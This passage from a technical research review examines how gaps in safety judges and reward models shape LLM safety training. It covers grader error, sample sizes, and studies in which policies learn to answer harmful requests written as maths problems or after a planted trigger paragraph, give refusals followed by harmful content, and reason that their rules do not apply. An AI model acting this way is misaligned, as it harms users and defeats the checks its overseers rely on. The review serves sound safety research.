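| Rewarded for safety, helpfulness and not refusing | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

Both graders rated the policy in the last row safer than before, but Qwen3-235B labeled 13.5% of the policy's answers unsafe, about seven times WildGuard's 1.9%. A transfer measurement could depend just as heavily on the choice of grader.

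The combined reward gives a refusal at most −5, an unsafe answer at most −10, and any other answer its helpfulness score. A harmful answer that Qwen3Guard misses therefore earns its helpfulness score, so any blind spot in Qwen3Guard could reward harm. This makes an independent grader especially important, because Qwen3Guard would approve the same harmful answers again if it also graded the evaluation.

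Qwen3-235B is not fully independent either, because a version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. It was the stricter of the two graders here, but it could still share some blind spots with Qwen3Guard.

### Choosing reference graders

Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

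$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

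A grader from the policy's own family adds another bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), every model family tested got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family. One reason, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Both policies in a transfer test come from the same starting model, so a constant bias of this kind cancels out when they are compared.

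A bias that differs between the two policies doesn't cancel out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that comparisons of attack success can mislead when the judge's error rates vary between models. If a grader instead catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones for every policy, it would report true rates of 40%, 4% and 22% as 33.2%, 5.1% and 19.2%. Measured transfer shrinks from 18 points to 14, but the transfer fraction is still 50%, because the errors shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

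If the grader shares the training judge's blind spot and catches only half of the blinded policy's harmful answers, that policy's measured harmful-answer rate is 12.6%. The transfer fraction then drops to 26%, and the experimenters would report about half the true effect.

The reference grader also needs the complete safety policy. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges reduced exploitation but didn't prevent it when the rubric left out important failures. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the starting model when they didn't. Even a strong grader could therefore have the same blind spot as the blinded judge if it reads the same instructions, which omit a clause of the policy.

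Human labels are the best check on the graders. The Jev researchers had annotators label 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard, the reference grader, had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful", so Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated Jev's misses. Across the whole audit, ten confidently passed answers had a final label of "harmful", and the much stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. But the two annotators never both labeled a confidently passed answer harmful, so these cases were hard for people too.

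It is reasonable to use two graders from different developers, neither related to the training judge or the policy, and have people label a sample of answers from each policy and region. The annotators should not know which policy wrote an answer. If the two graders lead to different conclusions about transfer, the human sample should include many of the answers they graded differently.

### How many requests the comparison needs

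Suppose each policy answers 300 requests inside the blind spot, and compliance is about 10%. The standard error of one rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{300}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, about 2.4 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 4.8 points. So 300 requests per region are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points, ignoring variation between training runs.

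An observed difference must be at least 5 points to count as significant. If the true difference were 5 points, about half of experiments would miss it. Experimenters need about 680 requests per region to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. With 300 per region, the true rise has to be about 8 points for the same chance of detection. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes this kind of calculation.

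The transfer fraction is noisier than the three rates used to calculate it. With 300 requests and rates of 40%, 4% and 22%, the fraction is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

Testing very safe policies takes far more requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would have only an 18.7% chance.

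Giving both policies the same requests reduces the noise, because some requests are easy or hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for paired comparisons. If the two policies' results correlate at 0.5 across requests, the 4.8-point margin shrinks to 3.4.

Sampling several answers per request adds less information than the number of answers suggests. Eight answers to each of 300 requests make 2,400 answers, but if answers to the same request correlate at 0.5, they are worth only about 530 independent ones. Treating them all as independent makes the error bars too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, and it avoids this problem by resampling whole questions. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any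 difference must be an error of the method. A blind-spot test can easily include the same check.

Variation between training runs adds error beyond the sampling error. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models several times on the same data with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap nearly twice the 5-point margin. If compliance typically varies by 4 points between runs, three runs per judge leave a margin of at least 6 points, however many requests the experimenters use.

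### What else to record

Many answers are partly harmful, such as an outline of a fraud that leaves out the key steps. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for answers whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. The Jev researchers counted these as safe when they measured harm, while the Qwen team's safety-only reward counted them as unsafe. Experimenters can compute transfer with each way of counting. If transfer appears only when controversial answers count as harmful, the blind spot mainly affected borderline answers.

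Some answers open with a refusal and then provide the harmful content anyway. The Jev study found 310 such answers late in the runs that used WildGuard as the training judge, based on labels from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of them unsafe. An experimenter using Qwen3Guard alone would have missed almost all of this harm, so it makes sense to count such answers separately and check that the graders catch them.

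Searching for refusal phrases is an even weaker test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly gave a model the same harmful requests. The success rate was 100% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a language model graded the content, and an estimated 42% in an informal manual review. The researchers also warn that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer to it later. Every policy should therefore get the same number of attempts per request, at the same temperature.

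Answer length can also affect the graders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses an earlier finding that measured attack success falls as answers get longer, and suggests that the judge's errors may vary with length. Experimenters should give all the policies the same length limit and record how long each policy's answers are.

Experimenters also need to measure how often each policy refuses harmless requests. The safety-only policy in the Qwen experiment looked nearly perfect because it refused almost everything, and a blinded policy that did the same would show no transfer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder case, in which safety reinforcement learning made a chat model better at refusing harmful requests but less willing to help with harmless ones. A later training stage reversed both changes. The harmless test requests should include some close to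 the blind spot, such as requests for a company's public address.

A single checkpoint can misrepresent a run. In one Jev-study run with GPT-4o mini as the harm judge, the policy complied with 73.0% of HarmBench requests at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. Comparing two judges at any single step could have reversed their ranking. The experimenters should choose the checkpoints before training and report them all, since picking the one with the largest effect afterwards would exaggerate the result.

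### Reading the results

The table below assumes that the policy complied with 40% of harmful requests in both regions before training, and that training with the full judge reduced both rates to 4%. The first two columns show compliance after training with the blinded judge.

| Inside | Outside | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | Refusals learned elsewhere carried into the blind spot | Whether the positive control worked and the graders catch harm inside |
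| 22% | 4% | Refusals carried over about halfway | The run without the category's prompts, to see whether missing practice explains the gap |
| 40% | 4% | Training did nothing inside the blind spot | The same run, and how much harm the starting policy wrote there |
| 65% | 4% | Training encouraged harm inside the blind spot | Whether harmful answers earned more than refusals, and the run without a safety reward |
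| 22% | 22% | The judge was less accurate everywhere | The judge's false-pass rate outside, and the scattered-error run |
| 65% | 15% | Harm learned inside may have spread | The judge's false-pass rate outside, since a leaking blind spot looks the same |
| 4% | 15% | Blinding damaged the judge elsewhere, or the difference is chance | Other seeds and the judge's false-pass rate outside |
| 1% | 1% | The blinded policy may refuse more of everything | Refusals of harmless requests |

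## Results when the judge misses a harm topic

No published study appears to have removed a harm category from a reward model's training data or a judge's rubric and then trained a policy with that reward model or judge. The closest work on missing rubric clauses, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, concerns unintentional gaps in how rubrics cover answer quality, such as precision and relevance, not missing harm categories.

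### Safety training with Jev as the judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* trained two small open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Jev as the safety judge. Jev's natural blind spot covers about 11% of harmful answers (30 of 267). Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was harmful. On borderline and ordinary prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was a refusal, so the policy lost reward by refusing.

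The table shows passed harm, the measure introduced earlier of how much harm the judge confidently passes, as a percentage of all answers to harmful prompts. Each arrow links the value for the first 50 training steps to the value for steps 150–299. All these runs used Llama, with two seeds per reward. Before training, Llama gave harmful answers to 28.7% of HarmBench requests.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Seed | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard's labels | Passed harm, by gpt-oss-120b's labels | Harmful answers on HarmBench after training |
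|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 42 | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% | 4.0% |
| Jev's probability | 43 | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% | 15.3% |
| Jev's verdict as pass/fail | 42 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% | 16.3% |
| Jev's verdict as pass/fail | 43 | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard's probability | 42 | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% | 4.0% |
| WildGuard's probability | 43 | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% | 6.3% |

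When the reward was Jev's probability, passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main run. Besides the two policies in the table, the researchers trained nine more with the same kind of reward, some on Qwen, some with a helpfulness term and some with weaker or stronger optimization. Passed harm fell in all 11 runs according to Qwen3Guard's labels and in 10 according to gpt-oss-120b's. Using Qwen3Guard's labels, the 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero in seven of the 11 runs.

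Passed harm still fell more slowly than the rest. With seed 42, the harm that Jev caught or was unsure about fell by 72%, while passed harm fell by 64%. With seed 43, the figures were 78% and 25%. If passed harm had fallen as fast as the rest, it would have ended at about 0.4% in both runs instead of 0.54% and 1.30%. This gap is the study's closest measure of transfer, but it is only a guess, because the answers Jev misses may be milder or more ambiguous than the ones it catches, and so harder to train away under any judge.

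The two seeds also ended far apart on HarmBench, at 4.0% and 15.3%, although only the random seed differed. Qwen showed a similar spread in runs where Jev passed its uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini. One seed ended with harmful answers to 6.0% of HarmBench requests and the other to 23.7%, close to Qwen's starting rate of 24.0%. The confidence intervals for passed harm account for the choice of prompts within a run but not for this variation between runs.

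The researchers added the helpfulness term only on borderline and ordinary prompts, so it could not reward a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. Passed harm fell in all four runs with the term, including from 1.02% to 0.03% in one Qwen run. A developer who rewards helpfulness on every prompt would not have this protection.

### Why a pass/fail reward let more harm through

The pass/fail runs used the same judge and pool of prompts and changed only the reward, which was 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below 50% and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose by 1.5 points with one seed and 1.7 with the other. Both rises were statistically significant by Qwen3Guard's labels and met the study's criterion for escape. HarmBench results still improved from 28.7% to under 17%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved the reward.

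The GRPO formula suggests that the form of the reward matters because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. When Jev confidently passes a harmful answer, it still gives that answer a small probability of harm, up to 7%. If the harmful answer therefore gets a reward of 0.95 while seven refusals in the same group get 0.99, its advantage is the full −2.47. A confident miss can thus still push the policy away from harm, provided Jev rates it slightly worse than a refusal. If the rewards are rounded to pass or fail, all eight answers get 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

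Missed harmful answers can also gain reward when Jev catches other harmful answers in the same group. In a group with four caught answers, three refusals and one missed harmful answer, the pass/fail reward gives the missed answer +0.94, the same as the refusals. The probability reward gives it about +0.87 if the caught answers earn 0.05 each. So both rewards raise missed harm in mixed groups, but only the probability reward can lower it in groups where every other answer is a refusal. The researchers did not test this explanation.

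They do point to the reward's form as the likely cause. In other runs, GPT-4o mini judged every answer to a harmful prompt and also returned only pass or fail. Passed harm rose in both of these Llama runs, though not significantly, and fell slightly in both Qwen runs. The researchers didn't train Qwen on Jev's pass/fail verdicts, so the escape result is based on two runs of one model.

### Health prompts

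After seeing these results, the researchers had GPT-4o mini sort the 4,800 harmful training prompts by topic, and 479 were medical or mental-health prompts. In the two pass/fail runs, passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on these prompts. It rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points on all other prompts, which was not significant. In the four Llama runs where GPT-4o mini gave some or all of the verdicts, passed harm also rose significantly on health prompts but not on the others.

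The rise was therefore steepest on health, at 5.2 points. But health prompts were only a tenth of the harmful ones, so they contributed about 0.5 points of the total 1.5-point rise. The other topics contributed the rest through a much smaller rise on many more prompts.

This split is the study's only evidence on a specific harm topic, and it is fragile. The researchers chose it after the fact, and the early window contained only 54 to 59 harmful health prompts per run. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the change on health prompts was not significant in any of the six runs. The researchers also did not measure whether Jev misses health-related harm more often than other harm, as a blind-spot explanation would require. They suggest a study that trains and tests a policy on a single health topic.

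### A different judge with a different gap

In two Llama runs, the researchers used WildGuard instead of Jev to detect both harm and refusals. By Qwen3Guard's labels, passed harm stayed near 0.2%. But by gpt-oss-120b's labels, it rose in both runs, and the rise in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. These levels aren't comparable with Jev's, because WildGuard had to be 99% confident for a pass to count, against 93% for Jev. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the share of the remaining harm that WildGuard confidently passed also grew, from about 10% to 66% in one run and from 9% to 59% in the other.

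Most of the additional harmful answers that passed were the kind described earlier, which open with a refusal and then comply. Qwen3Guard nearly always missed these. StrongREJECT is a set of 313 harmful requests with its own grader, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. The policies trained on WildGuard scored 0.046 and 0.031 on it, compared with 0.018 for the untrained model, which supports gpt-oss-120b's labels. HarmBench gave the opposite result, with harmful answers falling to 4.0% and 6.3%.

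WildGuard's gap seems to depend more on the form of an answer than on its topic. The rise came from prompts outside health, and nothing suggests that it was concentrated in any one kind of harm. Still, these runs show that a trained policy can look much safer by one reference grader's labels while a second grader's labels show it getting worse on the cases its judge misses.

### How much of the passed harm was real

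These percentages come from automated graders. The human audit described earlier covered answers from late in two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. In that audit, only 13.3% of the 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged were harmful (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The figure rises to 33.3% if an answer counts as harmful when either annotator called it harmful.

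The table above counts only answers that Qwen3Guard labelled outright unsafe. People audited 18 of those and judged two harmful, or 11.1%. In the two audited runs, passed harm ended at 1.04% and 1.09%. If only 11.1% of it was really harmful, the true level was about 0.12%, or roughly one answer in 850. That estimate rests on only two harmful answers, so it could easily be off by a factor of three.

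The audit covers only the last 50 steps of those two runs, so it can't confirm that real passed harm fell during training. It also leaves out the pass/fail and WildGuard runs, so no human has checked the answers behind the two signs of escape. The rises in those runs could come mostly from borderline answers that Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-120b judged more strictly than people would. They could also be real, since a policy may drift towards subtler harm that graders and people both find hard to classify.

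### What the Jev runs say about a removed category

The Jev study has several of the controls needed to test inheritance. It reports benchmark results for the starting policy, uses two reference graders that never enter the reward, trains every arm with two seeds, and changes the reward while holding the judge fixed. It has no full-coverage baseline, which would be hard to build because even frontier models share most of Jev's blind spot. It also lacks a run without the affected prompts and a run with the same number of errors scattered at random. The study therefore shows how passed harm changed during training, but not how much lower it would have been with a judge that lacked the blind spot.

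Deliberately removing a category from the judge would also create a much more severe blind spot. Jev catches most harmful answers, so a policy that tries several kinds of harm will usually lose reward. A judge with the fraud category removed would pass about nine in ten harmful answers about fraud, so a policy would rarely lose reward for them.

Which of the Jev results is the better guide probably depends on how experimenters create the blind spot. A judge that misses a harm category but still returns graded scores might rate harmful answers slightly below refusals, as Jev seems to, and harm inside the blind spot might then keep shrinking. If the judge returns only pass or fail and still catches a tenth of the harm, the answers it misses can become more common as those it catches become rarer, as in the pass/fail runs. An override that passes everything removes both effects, because every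 group of answers inside the blind spot gets the same score.

### A critic that starts out trusting false health claims

The Jev policies seldom wrote answers in the blind spot even at the start. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied a policy that starts with a strong bad habit on one topic, using judges that penalise the habit only some of the time. This is the closest published work to a planted blind spot on a topic, although the habit is accepting false claims, not helping with harmful requests.

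The experiment is a simplified debate. A fixed model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and lies on half of them. A second model, the critic, decides whether to agree with each answer. The critic is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at the start of reinforcement learning it tends to accept lies on health questions but is a capable critic on other topics. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why it accepts a lie.

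The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except when it agrees with a lie about health. The judge then penalises it with probability c and otherwise gives it the full reward of 1. Brown and colleagues set c to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and also trained control critics without the habit against each of these judges. This is in effect the design described earlier, in which a judge lets harm through with a set probability, here 1 − c. A correct verdict always earns 1, so the critic never does better by accepting a lie, and lowering c only reduces the expected penalty for doing so.

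Before reinforcement learning, the critic with the habit caught 8% of the lies about health, and the ordinary model caught 56%. Under the perfect judge (c = 1), the critic with the habit caught about 58%, 64% and 74% at the last three checks. It was still improving when training stopped after 6,380 steps, while the control had levelled off near 90% long before. Each check used only about 54 lies, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, but the critic improved at each of these checks.

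As the judge got weaker, the critic with the habit fell steadily further behind its control. Brown and colleagues also tried two language models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, and placed each on the same scale by measuring how often it caught the critic accepting a health lie. Critics trained with these judges recovered about as well as critics trained with random judges that had the same catch rate, or slightly worse. This may be because a language model tends to miss the same questions every time, so on some questions the critic never loses reward for accepting a lie. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation.

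### Weak penalty or noisy penalty

Brown and colleagues caution that lowering c both reduces the average penalty for accepting a lie and makes the reward noisier, since the same verdict sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. The variance of that reward is c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5. They think the weaker penalty probably explains most of the effect, partly because, in theory, noise alone should mainly change how fast training converges. But they say the experiment can't establish this. Separating the two causes would require a judge that always gives a reward of 1 − c for accepting a lie, which they didn't test.

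For plain GRPO, the arithmetic suggests that the noise is the cause. The table shows, for each judge, the average advantage of the correct verdict when only one of the critic's eight verdicts on a health lie is correct.

| Chance that the judge penalises an accepted lie (c) | Chance that all eight verdicts earn 1 | Average advantage of the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | +2.47 |
| 0.5 | 1% | +0.87 |
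| 0.3 | 8% | +0.55 |
| 0.1 | 48% | +0.22 |

At c = 0.1, nearly half of these groups give the policy no training signal, and in the rest the correct verdict usually gets the same reward as five or six accepted lies. The noise-free judge at the same strength gives each accepted lie a reward of 0.9 and the correct verdict a reward of 1. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the correct verdict's advantage is again +2.47. A small but consistent penalty would therefore work as well as a large one.

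Brown and colleagues used NGRPO, a variant of GRPO that still discourages wrong answers when every answer in a group is wrong, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't reproduce the experiment. NGRPO also made recovery easier. Under plain GRPO, a critic that accepted a lie in all eight verdicts would have received no training signal even from a perfect judge, so it might have kept accepting the lie for longer.

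Random leniency is also a poor stand-in for a category that a judge never penalises. Brown and colleagues mention follow-up work in which the evaluator never penalises a fixed set of inputs, which removes the noise. They say this also delays recovery, but they have not yet published the figures. That experiment sounds closer to a planted blind spot than anything else reported up to late 2026.

The main controls are good. The perfect judge serves as a full-coverage baseline, the control critics show what each judge does to a policy without the habit, and every judge scores all other topics correctly. On the other hand, health was the only topic, so nobody knows whether another topic would behave the same way, and no run left the health questions out of training. Such a run would show whether practice on other topics is enough to break the habit. (A second experiment in the same post touches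 on that kind of carry-over, in a different setup.)

The results suggest that when a harm category is removed, a judge's gaps matter most if the policy already has the behaviour. They also show why the baseline has to run as long as the blinded arm. Even with the perfect judge, the critic was about 16 points behind its control at the last check. Experimenters who trained only against a weak judge could have blamed it for a shortfall that even a perfect judge would have left.

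### Two cost models compared by harm category

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compares, by category, policies that learned from different safety judges. Its method, CS-RLHF, is meant to improve on *Safe RLHF* by changing the training objective and the cost model, which scores harm. The *Safe RLHF* cost model learns mostly from pairs of answers ranked by harmfulness, while the CS-RLHF cost model learns from 2,500 single answers labeled safe or unsafe. The CS-RLHF objective applies a fixed penalty whenever average harm exceeds a threshold, while *Safe RLHF* keeps adjusting the size of the penalty during training.

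Pandit and colleagues gave both policies the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with 20 prompts in each of ten harm categories. Human evaluators read every answer and counted the unsafe ones.

| Category | Unsafe answers, Safe RLHF | Unsafe answers, CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Fraud and deception | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Disinformation | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
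| Privacy | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sexual and adult content | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harassment and discrimination | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Expert advice | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Physical harm | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Government decision-making | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Economic harm | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total | 86 of 200 | 17 of 200 |

The left-hand column shows where the policy failed. Pandit and colleagues did not measure either cost model's false-pass rate by category, so nothing in the study supports the conclusion that the older cost model had a blind spot for malware or covered economic harm well. Nobody removed a category from the older cost model, and the safety labels in *Safe RLHF* cover 14 kinds of harm.

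The cost models' overall errors also count against a blind-spot explanation, because the less safe policy learned from the older model, which let less harm through. The researchers trained a version of the new cost model on the older model's data and tested both on the same 1,000 answers. The older model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model missed 8 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. In a separate check with the curated cost model, the new model passed 72 answers that a human judged unsafe, and the older model passed 8 from the same set of 1,000.

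The older cost model's problem was that it flagged nearly everything. J is the share of the true signal that a judge keeps. If both cost models returned only pass or fail, J would be about 0.94 for the new one and 0.09 for the older one, which is as low as for the blinded judge inside its blind spot in the earlier example. But cost models return graded scores, which can still rank a mildly risky answer below a dangerous one, so the real loss of signal was probably smaller.

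Pandit and colleagues separated the effect of the cost model from that of the training objective by training a policy on each combination and testing every policy on the same 200 prompts.

| Cost model | Objective | Answers that people judged safe | Answers that WildGuard judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 71.0% | 68.0% |
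| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Replacing the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 14 percentage points under the older objective and by 24 under the new one. The choice of judge evidently matters, and the estimates of its effect from human raters and WildGuard are close. But the two cost models differ in their training data, their loss function and the kinds of answers they saw, so the comparison doesn't show which difference produced the gain. The new model's training set also focuses on jailbreaks, and about 200 of the prompts collected for its training and test sets were designed on similar principles to JailbreakBench's. Some of the gain may come from that similarity.

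The category figures don't include the starting policy, so the 12 malware failures could be a habit that training failed to remove or one that it made worse. Each category also has only 20 prompts. For 2 unsafe answers out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the right-hand column can't show whether CS-RLHF left any category less safe than the others. Neither table reports results for more than one training run.

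Experimenters could run the missing experiment with the same setup by deleting one harm category from the 2,500 training answers, retraining the cost model, and training a second policy with everything else unchanged. Pandit and colleagues needed three to five hours on four A100 GPUs to train their cost model, and 232 to 240 GPU-hours for a full training cycle.

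## Results when the judge misses an attack style

When a judge misses an attack style, the same request can fall outside the blind spot if it is worded plainly and inside it if it is presented as an exercise. When the judge misses a topic instead, the requests inside the blind spot ask for different things than those outside it.

A judge that misses an attack style may still catch the same requests in plain words, which could help or hurt the policy. Refusals might carry over to the missed style more easily, because the policy practises refusing the plain versions. But the policy can also learn a rule based only on form, such as answering anything that looks like an exercise and refusing the rest. That rule would apply to every harm topic, and a benchmark of plainly worded requests would not reveal it.

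In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that corrupted feedback can pass through a reward model and leave the policy with a hidden trigger for harmful answers. The more recent experiments with detailed results reward harm outright, reward pleasing the user, or add errors to the reward model's training labels. None of them tests an otherwise sound safety judge that misses one attack style.

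### Rewarding harm only in mathematical form

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, to answer harmful requests only when they looked like maths problems. Each training step used 64 prompts, with 16 answers to each. The prompts came from 16 harmful requests from HarmBench, 8 borderline requests and 8 ordinary ones, and each request appeared once in plain words and once in a mathematical rewrite.

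A helpfulness judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 5, and the reward was their sum divided by 10. The researchers reversed the sign of the reward for harmful requests in plain words, but not for those in mathematical form. Under the judge's instructions, a flat refusal gets about 0.1 and a complete answer gets 1 before any sign change. Complying with a harmful request therefore earned about 0.9 more than refusing when the request was in mathematical form, and 0.9 less when it was in plain words. In the standard GRPO formula, one harmful answer grouped with 15 identical refusals gets an advantage of +3.75 if the request is in mathematical form and −3.75 if it is in plain words.

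The researchers rewarded harm when the request was written as a maths problem and penalised it when the request was in plain language. The judge always read the plain version, so the mathematical form never fooled it. This is a strong blind spot because it rewards harm, whereas a safety judge that merely overlooked harm in maths problems would give no signal.

Some policies first went through character training, which taught them a written constitution of five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. In some runs, a judge that checked answers against this constitution also replaced the helpfulness reward on the other prompts. The table shows how often the policies gave harmful answers to mathematical rewrites of 313 StrongREJECT requests, none of which appeared in training.

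| Policy | Before training | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, with the constitution judge on other prompts | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The original model gave no harmful answers to the same requests in plain words, and the trained policy gave hardly any. Training also made the policy somewhat more likely to comply with requests written as programming tasks, which never appeared in training, but barely more likely to comply with two other rephrasings. Someone who tested the policy only on plain StrongREJECT requests would have called it safe, although it answered four in five of them when they were written in mathematical form.

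### The control without harmful rewrites

Training on prompts in mathematical form might have weakened refusals even without a reward for harm. To check, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the 16 harmful rewrites in each step with borderline and ordinary prompts in plain words, and kept the borderline and ordinary prompts in mathematical form. After 60 steps, character-trained policies answered rewritten harmful requests roughly 8% of the time, about as often as the original model had before any training. Most of the rise to 60% therefore came from rewarding harmful answers.

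A judge that gives no signal on an attack style has much the same effect as leaving those prompts out of training, so this control may be the best available guide to what such a judge would do. It suggests that a judge that passed everything in mathematical form would have left these policies complying with about 8% of the rewritten requests. The estimate is loose because the control covered only character-trained models. There was also no full-coverage baseline, in which the judge penalises harm in both forms, so it isn't clear how much of the 8% a better judge would have removed.

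### Why the starting models differed

Character training delayed the harmful behaviour but didn't prevent it. The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay. A model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 58.7% after 60 steps, and the models with the rule averaged between 55.0% and 64.3%. The constitution's reasons for its rules also made little difference.

A lower starting rate is a more likely explanation. Each step includes 256 answers to harmful rewrites. A policy that answers 8% of them harmfully would produce about 20 rewarded answers per step, compared with two or three at 1%. The model without the harm rule also started below 1%. These counts are rough because the starting rates come from StrongREJECT and the training requests come from HarmBench. They still fit the earlier pattern, in which rare behaviours took longer to spread and then caught up.

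The constitution judge slowed the rise in compliance further, but compliance was still rising at step 120. Stopping at step 60 would have made careful judging of the other prompts look much more protective than it was. The later figures for this judge come from only six runs, one for each combination of model and starting point.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested a fixed opening paragraph as a trigger, rewarding harmful answers only when it came before the request. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. After 150 training steps, it answered 96% of harmful requests with the paragraph and under 1% without it.

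The policy may have given a few harmful answers at the start, even though the measured result was zero. A request counted as answered harmfully only if its three sampled answers averaged at least 3 for severity on a scale from 1 to 5. One answer rated 5 and two refusals rated 1 average 2.3, so that request would count as safe. The helpfulness judge also gave partial credit, so a slightly more forthcoming answer could score higher than a refusal, which would let training start moving the policy away from refusing.

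Midway through this run, the policy also answered up to a third of the requests that lacked the paragraph, but it later stopped. It seems to have first learned to comply more broadly, then learned from the penalty on ordinary requests to distinguish them from requests with the paragraph. A judge that misses an attack style but still works on ordinary requests would apply the same kind of correction. Measurements at a single checkpoint could therefore show compliance with ordinary requests that later disappears, though this result comes from only one run.

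### What the policies' reasoning suggests

A policy can learn to comply with an attack style because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm but justifies answering anyway. The models' reasoning before they answered suggests that both happened. At step 120, the character-trained models called the request harmful or considered whether to answer it in about 86% of their seriously harmful answers. The original model did so in about 24% of its seriously harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

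Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. A developer who reads the reasoning could therefore spot the problem more easily in the character-trained models. Putting the full text of their constitution in the instructions lowered compliance with harmful requests in all 12 policies tested, but most of the increase from training remained.

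### Writing style as a clue to the user

A reward can also make a policy's harmful behavior depend on the user's writing style without rewarding harm directly. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, against a judge that predicted how satisfied a user would be. In one setting, users asked a general chatbot about starting a harmful habit, such as smoking to control their weight. Half of the users wanted approval and half were open to caution. The judge had access to what each user wanted, but the policy could tell the groups apart only by how they wrote.

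Across the advice settings, refusals and cautious phrases lowered the predicted satisfaction, but asking the user a question raised it. A policy could therefore give safe answers that please users who seek approval without encouraging that habit. This makes the setup closer to an ordinary flawed judge than to a reward that directly favors harm.

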